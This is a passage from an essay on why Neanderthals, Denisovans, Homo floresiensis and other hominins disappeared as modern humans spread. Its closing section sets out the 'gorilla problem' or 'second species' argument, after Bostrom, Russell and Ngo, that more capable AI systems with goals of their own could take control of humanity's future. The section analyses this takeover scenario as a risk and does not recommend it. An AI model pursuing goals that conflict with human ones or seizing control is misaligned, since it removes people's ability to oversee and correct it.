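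Hunter-gatherers are more varied. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined 148 killings in 21 mobile societies and found that lone killers had committed more than half of them. Most arose from personal quarrels and few from war. But these societies are recent, and some lived under governments that discouraged fighting. Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues (2021), in *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, re-examined 61 people buried at Jebel Sahaba in the Nile valley more than 13,000 years ago and found over 100 injuries that earlier researchers had missed. Some injuries had healed and others had not, so these people had probably been attacked more than once.

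Violence in Europe is much older than the arrival of modern humans. *Bioengineering approaches to dynamic impact analysis for cranial fracture interpretation in archaeology* reports that nine skulls from Sima de los Huesos in Spain, about 430,000 years old, have injuries from around the time of death that are consistent with an attack. *Lethal Interpersonal Violence in the Middle Pleistocene* describes one skull from the site with two similar fractures on the forehead, apparently from two blows with the same object, either of which could have been fatal. Early modern humans in Europe attacked one another too. *State of the art forensic techniques reveal evidence of interpersonal violence* (Kranioti, Grigorescu and Harvati, 2019) attributes two large fractures in a skull about 33,000 years old from Cioclovina in Romania to violence. A wound on a Neanderthal could therefore have been inflicted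 by a modern human or by another Neanderthal.

Even rare killing could have contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction. If modern humans had killed one Neanderthal in every thousand each year, and births had otherwise matched deaths, the Neanderthal population would have halved in about 700 years and fallen to 5 per cent of its original size in 3,000. In a population of 5,000, that rate means five killings a year at first, across the Neanderthals' whole range. The survivors might have made up some of the loss by raising more children, since each would have had more game.

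### The candidate wounds

The best-known wound is that of Shanidar 3, a Neanderthal man from Shanidar Cave in northern Iraq who lived about 50,000 years ago. Something sharp cut into one of his left ribs, and the bone had begun to heal before he died. Steven Churchill of Duke University and colleagues (2009) tried to identify the weapon. They first hoped to compare the rib with goat bones from a colleague's stabbing experiments, but the blows had damaged those bones too badly, according to Discover's *Did We Mate With Neanderthals, or Did We Murder Them?*

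The team then used a crossbow to fire stone-tipped weapons at pig carcasses at controlled speeds, according to *Time*. Blows as forceful as a spear thrust shattered the ribs around the wound. Lighter blows, like those from a thrown weapon, more often left a puncture like Shanidar 3's. His wound also sloped downwards at about 45 degrees, which *Prehistoric Cold Case Hints of Interspecies Homicide* (2009) describes as consistent with a thrown weapon if he was standing. Churchill's team assumed that Neanderthals stabbed with heavy spears and that only modern humans had light throwing weapons, so they concluded that a modern human had most likely wounded him.

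The experiments are better evidence of how hard the blow was than of who struck it. John Hawks objects in Scientific American's *Homo Sapiens Fingered in Neandertal Cold Case* that they cannot rule out a weapon made by Neanderthals. Tests with copies of the Schöningen spears have shown that Neanderthals' wooden spears could be thrown, and a Neanderthal could also have stabbed with less than full force.

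A second injury from the same cave makes the angle less informative. Pomeroy, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for funerary behaviour and lethal trauma in a new Neanderthal individual*, describe Shanidar A, who died about 70,000 to 75,000 years ago. The left shoulder blade has a round hole 15 millimetres wide, with cracks spreading from it and a bevelled edge at the back. Bone fragments lay in the sediment directly beneath, and one fits the hole. The team concluded that a weapon, probably a wooden spear, had entered the chest from the front and above and passed through it, but could not tell whether this was an attack or a hunting accident. Geo News' *Bones from Iraqi cave hint at violence and compassion in Neanderthals* (2026) reports that the researchers consider violence among Neanderthals likelier than an accident or an attack by *Homo sapiens*. If they are right, Neanderthals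 could also inflict downward wounds.

The Neanderthal from Saint-Césaire in France is a better candidate on timing, because he lived when modern humans were in Europe. A sharp implement had fractured the top of his skull, but the wound had largely healed, which suggests that companions may have looked after him. *Earliest Cranio-Encephalic Trauma from the Levantine Middle Palaeolithic* cites Christoph Zollikofer and colleagues, who attributed the injury to a fight within his own group. The fracture itself cannot show which group the attacker belonged to. Live Science's *Did we kill the Neanderthals?* notes that there is no evidence that modern humans used the same cave.

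Excavators found a child's jaw with cut marks in an Aurignacian layer at Les Rois, also in France. Fernando Ramirez Rozzi and colleagues (2009) found that the jaw had Neanderthal features and that the marks resembled butchery marks on reindeer jaws from the site. Modern humans may have cut up a Neanderthal child, or the child may have been a modern human with some Neanderthal features, which is plausible because some early modern humans had recent Neanderthal ancestors. The marks do not show how the child died. Francesco d'Errico, a member of the team, suggested that people might have wanted the teeth for ornaments.

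### Head injuries in both populations

Researchers once took the many injuries on Neanderthal skeletons as a sign of unusually dangerous or violent lives. Beier et al. (2018), in *Similar cranial trauma prevalence among Neanderthals and Upper Palaeolithic modern humans*, tested this by counting uninjured skulls as well as injured ones. They used published descriptions of 836 skull bones from 114 Neanderthals and 90 modern humans who lived between 80,000 and 20,000 years ago. Cosmos' *Neanderthal head injury less common than thought* gives the raw counts as 9 injured Neanderthals (8 per cent) and 12 injured modern humans (13 per cent). After allowing for how much of each skull had survived, the team found similar injury rates in the two populations.

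Among both Neanderthals and modern humans, men had more head injuries than women. Neanderthals who died before the age of 30 had more head injuries than modern humans who died at the same age, but there was no such difference among those who died older. In *Same but different*, Beier and Harvati suggest that Neanderthals either suffered their injuries earlier in life than modern humans or were more likely to die young after surviving one.

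The study removes a reason to think that Neanderthals were unusually violent, but it cannot show whether modern humans attacked them. It counts injuries from falls and hunting accidents along with those from blows, and many of the Neanderthals lived long before modern humans settled in Europe. The samples are also small. If 8 per cent of one population and 16 per cent of the other had head injuries, a standard test on 114 and 90 skulls would fail to detect the difference more than half the time.

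### The butchered Neanderthals of Goyet

The clearest evidence of violence against Neanderthals in the period comes from Goyet in Belgium. Nearly a third of the 101 Neanderthal bones have marks from butchery or use as tools. People cut away flesh, separated joints and broke the bones for marrow, much as they did with horses and reindeer at the site. They also used some pieces to sharpen stone tools.

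*Highly selective cannibalism in the Late Pleistocene of Northern Europe* (Cosnefroy, Crevecoeur and colleagues, 2025) identified at least six people: four women or adolescent girls, a boy of about 6 to 12 and a newborn boy. The one bone from the newborn has no cut marks. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that his mother was not among the females they tested. The women and girls were short, averaging about 152 centimetres against 163 for Neanderthals generally, and had slender leg bones.

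Sulphur in bone reflects the local geology through food, and the sulphur in the adult and adolescent bones suggests that these people came from a single area away from Goyet. Their leg bones lack the features expected of people who travelled long distances. Cosnefroy and colleagues infer that one group singled out women and children from a neighbouring group, perhaps to weaken a rival by reducing its births. They point to a similar case at Gran Dolina, a much older site in Spain, where researchers have compared the selection of young victims to violence and cannibalism between chimpanzee communities.

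To test whether the victims could be a random sample, the team drew six people 10,000 times from model populations with ordinary patterns of death. Four females, no men and two children came up in at most 1.6 per cent of draws. That figure makes the result look more surprising than it is, because any exact combination of six people is fairly unlikely. If men and women had been equally likely to become victims, all four adults and adolescents would have been female one time in 16. The evidence for deliberate selection is therefore suggestive, and the victims' shared foreign origin strengthens it.

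Alternatively, the women may have moved to Goyet to join local partners, as women did at Chagyrskaya, and their new community may have eaten them. The sulphur measurements do not rule this out, because they cover only the adults and adolescents. But all four would have had to come from areas with the same sulphur signature, and moving for partners would not explain why no local man was among the dead.

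Researchers disagree about who the killers were. In 2016, Rougier and colleagues thought Neanderthals were most likely because nobody had found modern humans in the region from the time of the killings. *Stable isotopes reveal patterns of diet and mobility in the last Neandertals* left open in 2019 whether the killers were Neanderthals or modern humans. The 2016 argument has since weakened, because modern humans lived at Ranis, about 600 kilometres to the east, at roughly the same time, and Goyet has a few LRJ tools of the kind they made there.

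Cosnefroy and colleagues still favour Neanderthals as the likely cannibals. Neanderthals at other sites used human bones to sharpen tools, but nobody has found human-bone sharpeners at Upper Palaeolithic sites with signs of cannibalism. Cannibalism at those later sites also often involved funerals or special treatment of the skull. This is the best evidence available, but most of it concerns modern humans who lived much later than the LRJ people, who left so few remains that their habits are largely unknown.

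Even if Neanderthals did the killing, it could have contributed to their disappearance. A community of 20 might include five or six women of childbearing age, and losing four would end most births. In the Live Science article, the archaeologist April Nowell suggests that Neanderthal groups competed more with one another as their territory shrank. Modern humans could then have increased violence among Neanderthals simply by occupying land.

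### What the bones could reveal

Archaeologists can recognise a killing only if the weapon struck bone and that part of the bone survived. If one killing in three marked the skeleton and a fifth of each skeleton survived, archaeologists would see a wound on one victim in 15. The table applies this rate to 34 late Neanderthals, the number that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues sampled in Belgium and France.

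| Share of Neanderthal deaths caused by modern humans | Expected number with a visible fatal wound | Chance that none has one |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.07 | 93% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 63% |
| 50% | 1.1 | 32% |

The first row corresponds roughly to modern humans killing one Neanderthal in a thousand each year, if one in 30 died each year from all causes. Killings at that rate could halve a population in 700 years, yet the sample would probably contain no visible victims. Even if modern humans had caused a fifth of all deaths, the sample would more likely than not contain none. Finding no visible victims would therefore favour the lower rate over the higher one by only about three to two.

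A massacre would be easier to recognise. *Estimating trauma prevalence from incomplete human skeletal remains* gives skull injury rates of around 10 per cent in ordinary Neolithic samples and 50 per cent or more in massacre victims. But people killed in the open seldom become fossils, because scavengers and weather destroy the bodies. Most Neanderthal bones come from caves, where people lived or buried their dead. The lack of a massacre site is therefore weak evidence that no massacres took place. Finding one would show that one band had killed another, but not how often this happened elsewhere.

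### A border held by disease

Infection could have killed far more Neanderthals than violence, even if modern humans never intended it. In *Disease transmission and introgression can explain the long-lasting contact zone*, Greenbaum, Getz and colleagues (2019) proposed that disease could explain why modern humans reached the Levant more than 100,000 years ago but replaced Neanderthals across Eurasia only after about 50,000 years ago. The two populations had evolved largely apart for several hundred thousand years, so each had probably grown tolerant of infections that were new to the other. Bands that crossed into the other population's territory would have fallen ill, and disease would have thinned both populations near the border.

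The model gives each population a burden of disease

D = P × F

where *P* is the number of unfamiliar infections it can still catch and *F* is the share of vulnerable people whom an average epidemic infects. When the burden is high, groups avoid one another, which reduces *F*. But some contact continues, and children of mixed parentage bring in genes that protect against the other side's infections. *P* therefore falls gradually, at a rate that depends on the amount of contact. Both populations go through a long period of low contact before the burden lifts and the border can move.

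If one population starts with fewer unfamiliar infections, it adapts to them all first. Greenbaum and colleagues modeled a case in which modern humans faced 60 such infections and Neanderthals faced 100. By the time modern humans had adapted to all 60, Neanderthals had adapted to only about 25. The gap widened because modern humans, who were less burdened by disease, kept up more contact and so gained protective genes faster. They could then enter Neanderthal territory in good health while carrying infections that were still dangerous to Neanderthals.

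Greenbaum and colleagues had two reasons to expect this head start. Modern humans had evolved in the tropics, where more kinds of human infection exist, and Neanderthals had less genetic diversity, which may have made their immune defences less varied. In the team's second model, disease lowers population density and groups do not deliberately avoid one another. It produced a similar long standstill, but the gap between the populations did not always widen.

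Genetic dates fit this account poorly. In the model, protective genes pass between the populations throughout the standstill, which lasted tens of thousands of years. But nearly all Neanderthal DNA in living people comes from one period of mixing around 50,000 to 43,000 years ago, when the standstill was already ending. Modern humans who had adapted earlier in the Levant may have died out without passing on their immunity. The archaeological evidence there could also reflect separate occupations thousands of years apart, with no lasting border. Greenbaum and colleagues accept that contact may have been intermittent but did not model this, and they treated each population near the border as well mixed.

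Scattered hunter-gatherers are also unlikely to sustain fast epidemics. An infection like measles, which leaves survivors immune, needs several hundred thousand people in contact to keep going. In a band of 20, it would soon run out of people to infect. Infections that last for years, or that people keep catching from animals, are more plausible. Greenbaum and colleagues compare the Neanderthals with Native Americans after 1492, but the Europeans who infected Native Americans came from dense populations with livestock.

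Contact between Neanderthal groups would also have affected their risk from disease. The well-connected groups of Belgium could have passed an infection from valley to valley before they met any modern humans. Isolated groups, such as Thorin's in the Rhône valley, would have been safer from an epidemic but less able to replace members who died.

Researchers have found no direct evidence of an epidemic among Neanderthals. In 2024, Marcelo Briones and colleagues reported traces of an adenovirus, a herpesvirus and a papillomavirus in DNA data from Neanderthals at Chagyrskaya Cave, but the traces do not show that the viruses killed anyone. In 2025, Martin Sikora and colleagues searched the remains of 1,313 ancient people from the past 37,000 years for pathogens. The earliest infections caught from animals that they detected date from about 6,500 years ago, after herding had begun. But their samples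 start after the Neanderthals had disappeared, and many viruses store their genes as RNA, which rarely survives that long.

Useful Neanderthal immune variants spread among modern humans, which suggests that infection mattered to modern humans after contact but does not show what happened to Neanderthals. Greenbaum and colleagues propose looking for pathogen DNA at sites of both populations, and for a fall in the number of Levantine sites while the two were in contact. A fall would fit their model, but cold or drought could also cause one.

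## The fates of Denisovans and other Asian hominins

Archaeologists can compare hundreds of dates from dozens of sites to study the end of the Neanderthals, but for most other Asian hominins they have only a few caves or a single river bank. Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis*, *Homo luzonensis* and the last *Homo erectus* all seem to have disappeared within the past 120,000 years, while modern humans were spreading across Asia. If each had vanished soon after modern humans arrived, explanations that work only for Europe would look much weaker.

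With so few finds, a population may have lived on long after the latest one. If archaeologists had ten finds scattered at random over 100,000 years, the population could have survived up to 40,000 years after the latest find, at 95 per cent confidence, by a standard formula in palaeontology. With 50 finds the limit would be about 6,000 years, and with five about 110,000. Bone also decays quickly in the warm, wet ground of Southeast Asia, which makes late survivors there even easier to miss.

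### The first modern humans in Southeast Asia and Australia

The arrival of modern humans is also hard to date. *Palaeoenvironments and hominin evolutionary dynamics in southeast Asia* dates a person from Tam Pà Ling, a cave in Laos, to between 46,000 and 43,000 years ago, so modern humans were in mainland Southeast Asia by then. In 2023, Sarah Freidline and colleagues described a piece of skull and a piece of shinbone from deeper in the cave, and put the first modern humans there between 86,000 and 68,000 years ago. Two teeth from Lida Ajer, a cave on Sumatra, may be 73,000 to 63,000 years old. But the anatomist Eugène Dubois collected them in the nineteenth century, and later researchers had to work out which layer they came from.

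The islands of Wallacea, east of Borneo and Bali, never joined the Asian or Australian mainland, even when the sea was at its lowest. In January 2026, researchers reported a hand stencil on Muna, an island off Sulawesi, beneath a mineral crust at least 67,800 years old. They attributed it to modern humans, but no bones support this, and *A near-continuous archaeological record of Pleistocene human occupation at Leang Bulu Bettue* notes that other hominins had reached Sulawesi before *Homo sapiens*.

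Further south, the evidence points to a later arrival. On Timor, the last large island before Australia on the southern route, people were living at several sites from about 44,000 years ago, according to *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal*. At Laili, a rock shelter on the island, sediment from 62,000 to 52,000 years ago contains no trace of people. Anyone who reached Australia before then either took another route or left no trace at Laili.

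The earliest proposed date for people in Australia comes from Madjedbebe, a rock shelter in the north. Chris Clarkson and colleagues reported in 2017 that people had left stone tools there about 65,000 years ago. James O'Connell, Jim Allen and others objected that tools can sink through loose sand, for instance where termites burrow, and that other early Australian sites are no older than about 50,000 years.

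Neanderthal DNA also counts against an early arrival by the ancestors of Aboriginal Australians. Aboriginal Australians carry DNA from the same episode of interbreeding as everyone else outside Africa, and recent estimates place it no earlier than about 50,500 years ago. If these estimates are right, any people at Madjedbebe 65,000 years ago left few or no descendants, like the people of Ranis. But a 2025 study of mitochondrial DNA by Francesca Gandini and colleagues supported an arrival around 60,000 years ago. Its date depends on an assumed mutation rate, and mitochondrial DNA is inherited only through the maternal line, so the study is weaker evidence than whole genomes.

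Modern humans were widespread in the region by about 45,000 years ago. Some may have arrived at least 20,000 years earlier, but it is unclear how many there were or how long they lasted.

### Which fossils are Denisovan

Dating the last Denisovans requires knowing which fossils are Denisovan. The most complete candidate is the Harbin skull. According to Scientific American's *First Near-Complete Denisovan Skull Reveals What This Ancient Human Cousin Looked Like*, the man who handed it over claimed that his grandfather had dug it up in 1933 while building a bridge, hidden it in an abandoned well and confessed on his deathbed. One of the researchers suspects that the man found it himself. Either way, nobody knows exactly which layer the skull came from.

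Fu, Bai and colleagues (2025) recovered 95 proteins from the Harbin skull and found three variants characteristic of Denisovans (*The proteome of the late Middle Pleistocene Harbin individual*). A companion study extracted mitochondrial DNA from hardened dental plaque and linked it to an early Denisovan lineage from Siberia (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025). Xijun Ni, who led the team that had named the skull *Homo longi*, was not convinced. He told Science News (*‘Dragon Man’ skull may be the first from an enigmatic human cousin*) that researchers need more ancient proteins for comparison and that he suspected modern DNA had contaminated the sample.

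Contamination is unlikely to explain the result. Nobody living is known to carry Denisovan mitochondrial DNA, so DNA from a present-day handler would make the Harbin skull look modern. The small number of protein variants is a more reasonable worry, but the proteins and the DNA agree. *Candidate Denisovan fossils identified through gene regulatory phenotyping* also supports the link. The study compared disputed skulls with Denisovan anatomy predicted from patterns of gene regulation. Harbin was among the three closest matches, along with Dali, from China, and Kabwe 1, from Zambia. The match from southern Africa suggests that the method can also pick out skulls that resemble Denisovans but aren't Denisovan, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

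The Penghu jaw, which fishermen dredged from the sea floor off Taiwan, is less certainly Denisovan. Takumi Tsutaya and colleagues reported in 2025 that it contained two protein variants known from Denisovans. Two evolutionary biologists, Derek Taylor and Victor Albert, replied that the variants could have come from a modern human with some Denisovan ancestry, according to Science News. Their explanation is more plausible if the jaw is young, but it could date from either 190,000 to 130,000 or 70,000 to 10,000 years ago, when the sea was low enough for people to live there. Its thick bone and lack of a chin are unusual for a modern human.

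Researchers also disagree about what to call the Denisovans. In The New York Times (2025), Chris Stringer argued that they should be called *Homo longi*, the name already given to the Harbin skull. Hawks applied the interbreeding test and counted both Denisovans and Neanderthals as *Homo sapiens*.

### The last Denisovans

The sediment at Denisova Cave provides a much longer record than the few bones found there. *Pleistocene chronology and history of hominins and fauna at Denisova Cave* (Jacobs, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) combines 150 optical dates with tests for DNA in 963 sediment samples. Optical dating estimates when sunlight last reached grains of sand. The youngest sediment with Denisovan fossils or DNA is about 55,000 years old. Modern humans were there by 45,000 years ago.

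The gap of 10,000 years is uncertain because the optical dates cannot resolve gaps of several thousand years. DNA from this period is also scarce in one of the cave's three chambers. Phosphates had damaged deposits there that formed between about 52,000 and 28,000 years ago, and only one of 164 samples from these and later layers yielded ancient hominin DNA. *Pleistocene sediment DNA reveals hominin and faunal turnovers at Denisova Cave*, an earlier study, noted that Denisovans and Neanderthals may still have been using the cave when modern human DNA first appeared in it.

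One layer contained a Denisovan molar and, about two metres away, a deer-tooth pendant with modern human DNA on it, but this is weak evidence that the two populations were there at the same time. Some sand grains in the layer are far older than others, and the molar lay only five centimetres above an older layer. Jacobs and colleagues concluded that the molar had probably moved up from below and that the pendant was 25,000 to 20,000 years old.

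Jacobs and colleagues also looked for a climatic cause. When the climate changed sharply around 200,000 to 170,000 and 130,000 to 100,000 years ago, the animals around the cave changed too. No such change accompanied the disappearance of the Denisovans, and climate simulations suggest that the Altai remained suitable for them. They therefore considered low numbers, competition or encounters with modern humans more likely causes. Their conclusion is reasonable, but a small population could have died out during a dry spell that did not harm hyenas and bison.

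Denisovans had become scarce at the cave once before. Most of the hominin DNA from 150,000 to 80,000 years ago is Neanderthal, and the Denisovans who were common afterwards belonged to a different maternal lineage from the earlier ones, so one Denisovan population had probably replaced another. The disappearance around 55,000 years ago could also have been local at first, so the harder question is why no other Denisovans came back.

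Some Denisovans were still alive elsewhere. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Middle and Late Pleistocene Denisovan subsistence at Baishiya Karst Cave*, tested the collagen of 1,857 bone and tooth fragments from a cave 3,280 metres up on the Tibetan Plateau. One fragment, a five-centimetre piece of rib, was hominin, and its other proteins matched those of Denisovans. It lay in a layer between 48,000 and 32,000 years old. University of Copenhagen (2024) called it the youngest Denisovan fossil found so far.

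The date is for the layer that contained the rib, not for the rib itself. However, the team found that collagen in the rib had decayed about as much as in bones radiocarbon-dated to 50,000 to 30,000 years ago, so the rib is unlikely to have come from a much older layer. If every age in the layer's date range is equally likely, there is an even chance that this person lived less than 40,000 years ago, when modern humans were living at Tianyuan, about 1,250 kilometres away. Stone tools from Nwya Devu, higher on the plateau, are 40,000 to 30,000 years old. Archaeologists usually credit them to modern humans, but the site has no human bones.

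Xia and colleagues found no other hominin in the layers from the Denisovans' occupation of the cave, though they dug only two small trenches. They also recovered Denisovan DNA from the layer above the rib, and were still dating that layer in 2024. Cut marks and broken bones show that the cave's occupants ate wild sheep, yak, horses and marmots, and took feathers from eagles. People who hunted so many species would not have starved if one had disappeared.

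The last fossil found in a place can be much older than the end of the population it came from. The only hominin tooth from Cobra Cave in Laos, which researchers attribute to a Denisovan, is 164,000 to 131,000 years old. But the Denisovan DNA in living people comes from interbreeding after about 49,000 to 45,000 years ago, so Denisovans must have survived somewhere in Asia for at least 80,000 years after that person died. If the disputed evidence of late interbreeding near New Guinea is right, Denisovans were also still alive after the date of the Tibetan rib.

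### Liang Bua and the drought on Flores

Hominins were living on Flores by about a million years ago, probably after drifting there by accident. *Early evolution of small body size in Homo floresiensis* argues that they descended from *Homo erectus* and became small within about 300,000 years. They stayed small until they disappeared.

The excavators of Liang Bua cave first thought the best-known *Homo floresiensis* skeleton was about 18,000 years old, which would have meant that the species and modern humans shared the region for some 30,000 years. The date was wrong because erosion had removed part of the old deposits and much younger sediment had filled the space beside what remained, so charcoal from the young sediment lay near the old bones at a similar depth. In 2016, Thomas Sutikna and colleagues corrected the sequence. The bones are about 100,000 to 60,000 years old, and the latest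 stone tools credited to *Homo floresiensis* are about 50,000 years old.

Modern humans reached the cave soon afterwards. Veatch, Alamsyah and colleagues (2026), in *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua reveals the behavioral and technological capabilities*, date modern humans' earliest use of fire there to about 46,000 years ago. *Lithic Miniaturization* finds that toolmakers there switched from volcanic rock to finer-grained chert between 50,000 and 47,000 years ago, and that ash from an eruption separates the layers before and after the switch. No layer contains both kinds of hominin. The change in stone is only indirect evidence of who made the tools, but it suggests that modern humans took over within a few thousand years.

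In December 2025, Michael Gagan and colleagues proposed that drought drove *Homo floresiensis* out of Liang Bua. Archaeology Magazine's *Drought May Have Triggered “Hobbit” Extinction* (2025) explains that they studied a stalagmite from a nearby cave because stalagmites formed in dry conditions contain more magnesium. According to the University of Wollongong's *Severe drought linked to the decline of the hobbits 61,000 years ago*, the climate began to dry about 76,000 years ago. Between 61,000 and 55,000 years ago, summer rainfall fell to about half its modern level. Chemical traces in the teeth of *Stegodon*, a dwarf relative of elephants, show that the animals drank from the river when it was low. Their numbers at Liang Bua dropped sharply about 61,000 years ago.

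The drought could have reduced the population, but it does not explain the final disappearance very well. If *Homo floresiensis* made the tools that are about 50,000 years old, some of them were still using the cave 5,000 years after the worst of the drought. *Stegodon* had also survived earlier dry periods on Flores, according to *Direct dating of Pleistocene stegodon from Timor Island, East Nusa Tenggara*, which cites a proposal that a volcanic eruption killed off the Flores animals. Gagan suggested that hominins searching for water might have met modern humans elsewhere on the island, so his account does not rule out modern humans as a cause.

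It is also unclear how much *Homo floresiensis* depended on *Stegodon*. Veatch and colleagues fed a goat carcass to a Komodo dragon at a zoo, compared the tooth marks with cut marks made by stone tools, and then examined 3,155 pieces of *Stegodon* bone from Liang Bua. Dragon bites were concentrated on the meatiest parts. Ribs had many marks of both kinds, but parts with little meat, such as a toe and the skull, also had cut marks, which would be surprising if the hominins had reached the carcasses first. The researchers concluded that the dragons usually ate first and the hominins scavenged what was left. Hunting giant rats would also have yielded more for the effort than hunting *Stegodon*.

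There was no sign that *Homo floresiensis* used fire. None of 4,240 rodent bones from its layers was burnt, compared with about 20 per cent of 2,430 from later layers left by modern humans. Modern humans and late Neanderthals did not differ this much, since both used fire and hunted big game. A competitive advantage for modern humans is therefore more plausible on Flores than in Europe, though the later layers are less than 11,000 years old and may not represent the first arrivals.

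### Luzon and Java

*Homo luzonensis* is known only from Callao Cave in northern Luzon. Uranium-series dating gave minimum ages of about 67,000 years for a foot bone and 50,000 for another fossil, so the hominins could have died much earlier. The nearest early modern human fossil is a shinbone from Tabon Cave on Palawan, which is perhaps 47,000 years old, give or take about 10,000. These dates do not show that the two populations overlapped or that one followed soon after the other.

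The last known *Homo erectus* lived on Java. In the 1930s, excavators found skullcaps and shinbones at Ngandong, on a terrace of the Solo River. Dates published in 1996 suggested that the youngest were between 53,000 and 27,000 years old, recent enough for the species to have met modern humans. In 2020, Yan Rizal and colleagues dated the river's terraces and animal bones from the site, and concluded that the fossils were between 117,000 and 108,000 years old.

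The last known *Homo erectus*, from Ngandong on Java, lived at least 35,000 years before the disputed teeth on Sumatra, the earliest widely discussed evidence of modern humans nearby. The main evidence against a clear gap between the two species is a single tooth from Punung in eastern Java, perhaps 120,000 years old, which some researchers assign to a modern human and others to *Homo erectus*. Rizal and colleagues suggested that rainforest had replaced the open woodland in which *Homo erectus* lived. Floods probably swept the Ngandong bones together, so the bones date from one short period near the end of a long history, and later survivors could have lived elsewhere on Java.

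The table brings the dates together.

| Hominin and site | Last secure date (years ago) | First modern humans nearby (years ago) | What the gap allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denisovans, Denisova Cave | about 55,000 | at least 45,000, in the same cave | Dating errors leave room for a short overlap |
| Denisovans, Baishiya Karst Cave | 48,000–32,000 | about 40,000 near Beijing; perhaps 40,000–30,000 on the plateau | Overlap in Asia is likely, but a meeting at the cave is unproven |
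| Denisovans, Cobra Cave | 164,000–131,000 | 46,000–43,000, perhaps 86,000–68,000 | Nothing about the end, since Denisovans survived elsewhere |
| Probable Denisovan, Penghu | 190,000–130,000 or 70,000–10,000 | unclear | Nothing without a better date |
| *Homo floresiensis*, Liang Bua | bones 60,000; tools 50,000 | about 46,000, in the same cave | Modern humans followed within a few thousand years |
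| *Homo luzonensis*, Callao Cave | at least 50,000 | perhaps 47,000, on Palawan | Nothing, because the bones could be much older |
| *Homo erectus*, Ngandong | 117,000–108,000 | perhaps 73,000–63,000, on Sumatra | Probably gone before modern humans arrived |

### What small islands add

Flores covers about 14,000 square kilometres. At a density of two hominins per 100 square kilometres, it would support 280, and at ten it would support 1,400. Smaller bodies need less food, so *Homo floresiensis* may have lived more densely than larger hominins, but its total population was probably no more than a few thousand. In simulations, Neanderthal populations of 1,000 could die out if finding partners became even moderately difficult.

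An island population also has nowhere to retreat. Neanderthals could leave a cold valley for southern Europe, and their descendants could resettle it centuries later. When Denisovans left the Altai, others from the same wider population could take their place. If a band on Flores died of thirst, newcomers were unlikely to arrive from outside to replace it. Java was different because it joined the mainland whenever sea level was low enough.

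Yet hominins had lasted on Flores for about 950,000 years, through many droughts and eruptions. Even if their risk of extinction had been only 5 per cent in every 10,000 years, their chance of surviving that long would have been less than 1 per cent. As with the Neanderthals, a disappearance by chance just as modern humans arrived would be a remarkable coincidence. This argument assumes that one population lived there throughout and that the last drought and eruption were no worse than earlier ones. Nobody has shown either.

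Modern humans were a new kind of competitor for *Homo floresiensis* and perhaps a new predator. Komodo dragons and crocodiles lived on Flores before hominins arrived, but *Early evolution of small body size in Homo floresiensis* argues that these reptiles cannot have been a serious danger, because the hominins became small despite them. Modern humans, who hunted and cooked, could have taken the rats and the remaining *Stegodon* before *Homo floresiensis* got to them. There is no direct evidence of this competition, and no known *Homo floresiensis* bone shows that a modern human killed the individual.

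Losing prey matters more on an island, where few large animals live. *Stegodon* and a giant stork disappeared from Liang Bua at about the same time as *Homo floresiensis*. But large animals can disappear from islands without people causing it. On Timor, *Stegodon* lived about 130,000 years ago, at least 80,000 years before the first known inhabitants, and the researchers who dated it think it died out before any hominins arrived. Komodo dragons still live on Flores, so some meat-eaters survived the loss of *Stegodon*, although reptiles need far less food than mammals of the same size.

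### How this compares with Europe

In Asia as in Europe, archaeologists seldom find modern humans and archaic hominins in the same undisturbed layer. Ash separates them at Liang Bua, and empty layers separate them in many European caves. The child of a Neanderthal mother and a Denisovan father shows that different hominins met around Denisova Cave, but no one has found a comparable child with a modern human parent there.

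The last Neanderthals in Europe, the last known Denisovans in the Altai and *Homo floresiensis* all disappeared between about 55,000 and 40,000 years ago. Flores had its worst drought from 61,000 to 55,000 years ago, and severe cold struck central Europe around 44,000 years ago and again after 41,000. The animals around Denisova Cave hardly changed. A single climatic event is therefore a poor explanation for all three disappearances, and the most obvious thing they had in common is the spread of modern humans. *Homo erectus* on Java is the most likely exception, and its disappearance shows that a hominin could vanish without modern humans nearby.

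Denisovan DNA survives in living people, as Neanderthal DNA does, so some Denisovans or their children joined modern human groups. In 2018, Serena Tucci and colleagues looked for evidence of similar interbreeding on Flores. They sequenced the genomes of people from Rampasasa, a village near Liang Bua whose inhabitants are unusually short, and found Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA but none from a more distant hominin. Either modern humans and *Homo floresiensis* had no children together, or those children have no descendants among the people tested.

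## Great apes and extinct hominins as an argument about AI risk

Modern humans are the only hominins left, and the other great apes survive in numbers that depend largely on human decisions. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this as a warning about machines more capable than people. Their argument has five steps:

1. Humans came to control the fate of other apes and hominins because of their cognitive abilities.
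2. AI systems may come to exceed humans in those abilities.
3. The abilities that gave humans control over other species would give AI systems control over humans.
4. Control may therefore pass to AI systems.
5. Human survival would then depend on what those systems do.

The first three steps are premises, and the last two follow from them. Writers often leave the third unstated, but the argument fails without it, because an ability that decides one contest may be useless in another. No step assumes that AI would be hostile. To conclude that people would probably die out, we would also have to show that the systems' goals conflict with human survival.

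### How the argument developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in the preface to his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that the fate of the gorillas "now depends more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves", and that human fate would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence, a system far more capable than people in almost every field. In his account, a modest human advantage in general intelligence compounded because each generation built on the achievements of the last. He added that people have an advantage gorillas never had, because people get to build the machines.

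Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he asks whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. He says the ancestors of gorillas accidentally created the human lineage about ten million years ago. The word "created" makes the comparison with AI look closer than it is, because those apes were also our ancestors and did not build anything.

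Richard Ngo named it the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Ngo argued that people are in control because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AI systems that surpassed people at those tasks, and did not have the goal of obeying them, could leave humanity as the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Unlike the gorilla version, his argument has premises about the systems' goals. He defended the claims that people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, that it will pursue large-scale goals of its own, that those goals will conflict with human ones, and that it will gain control of humanity's future.

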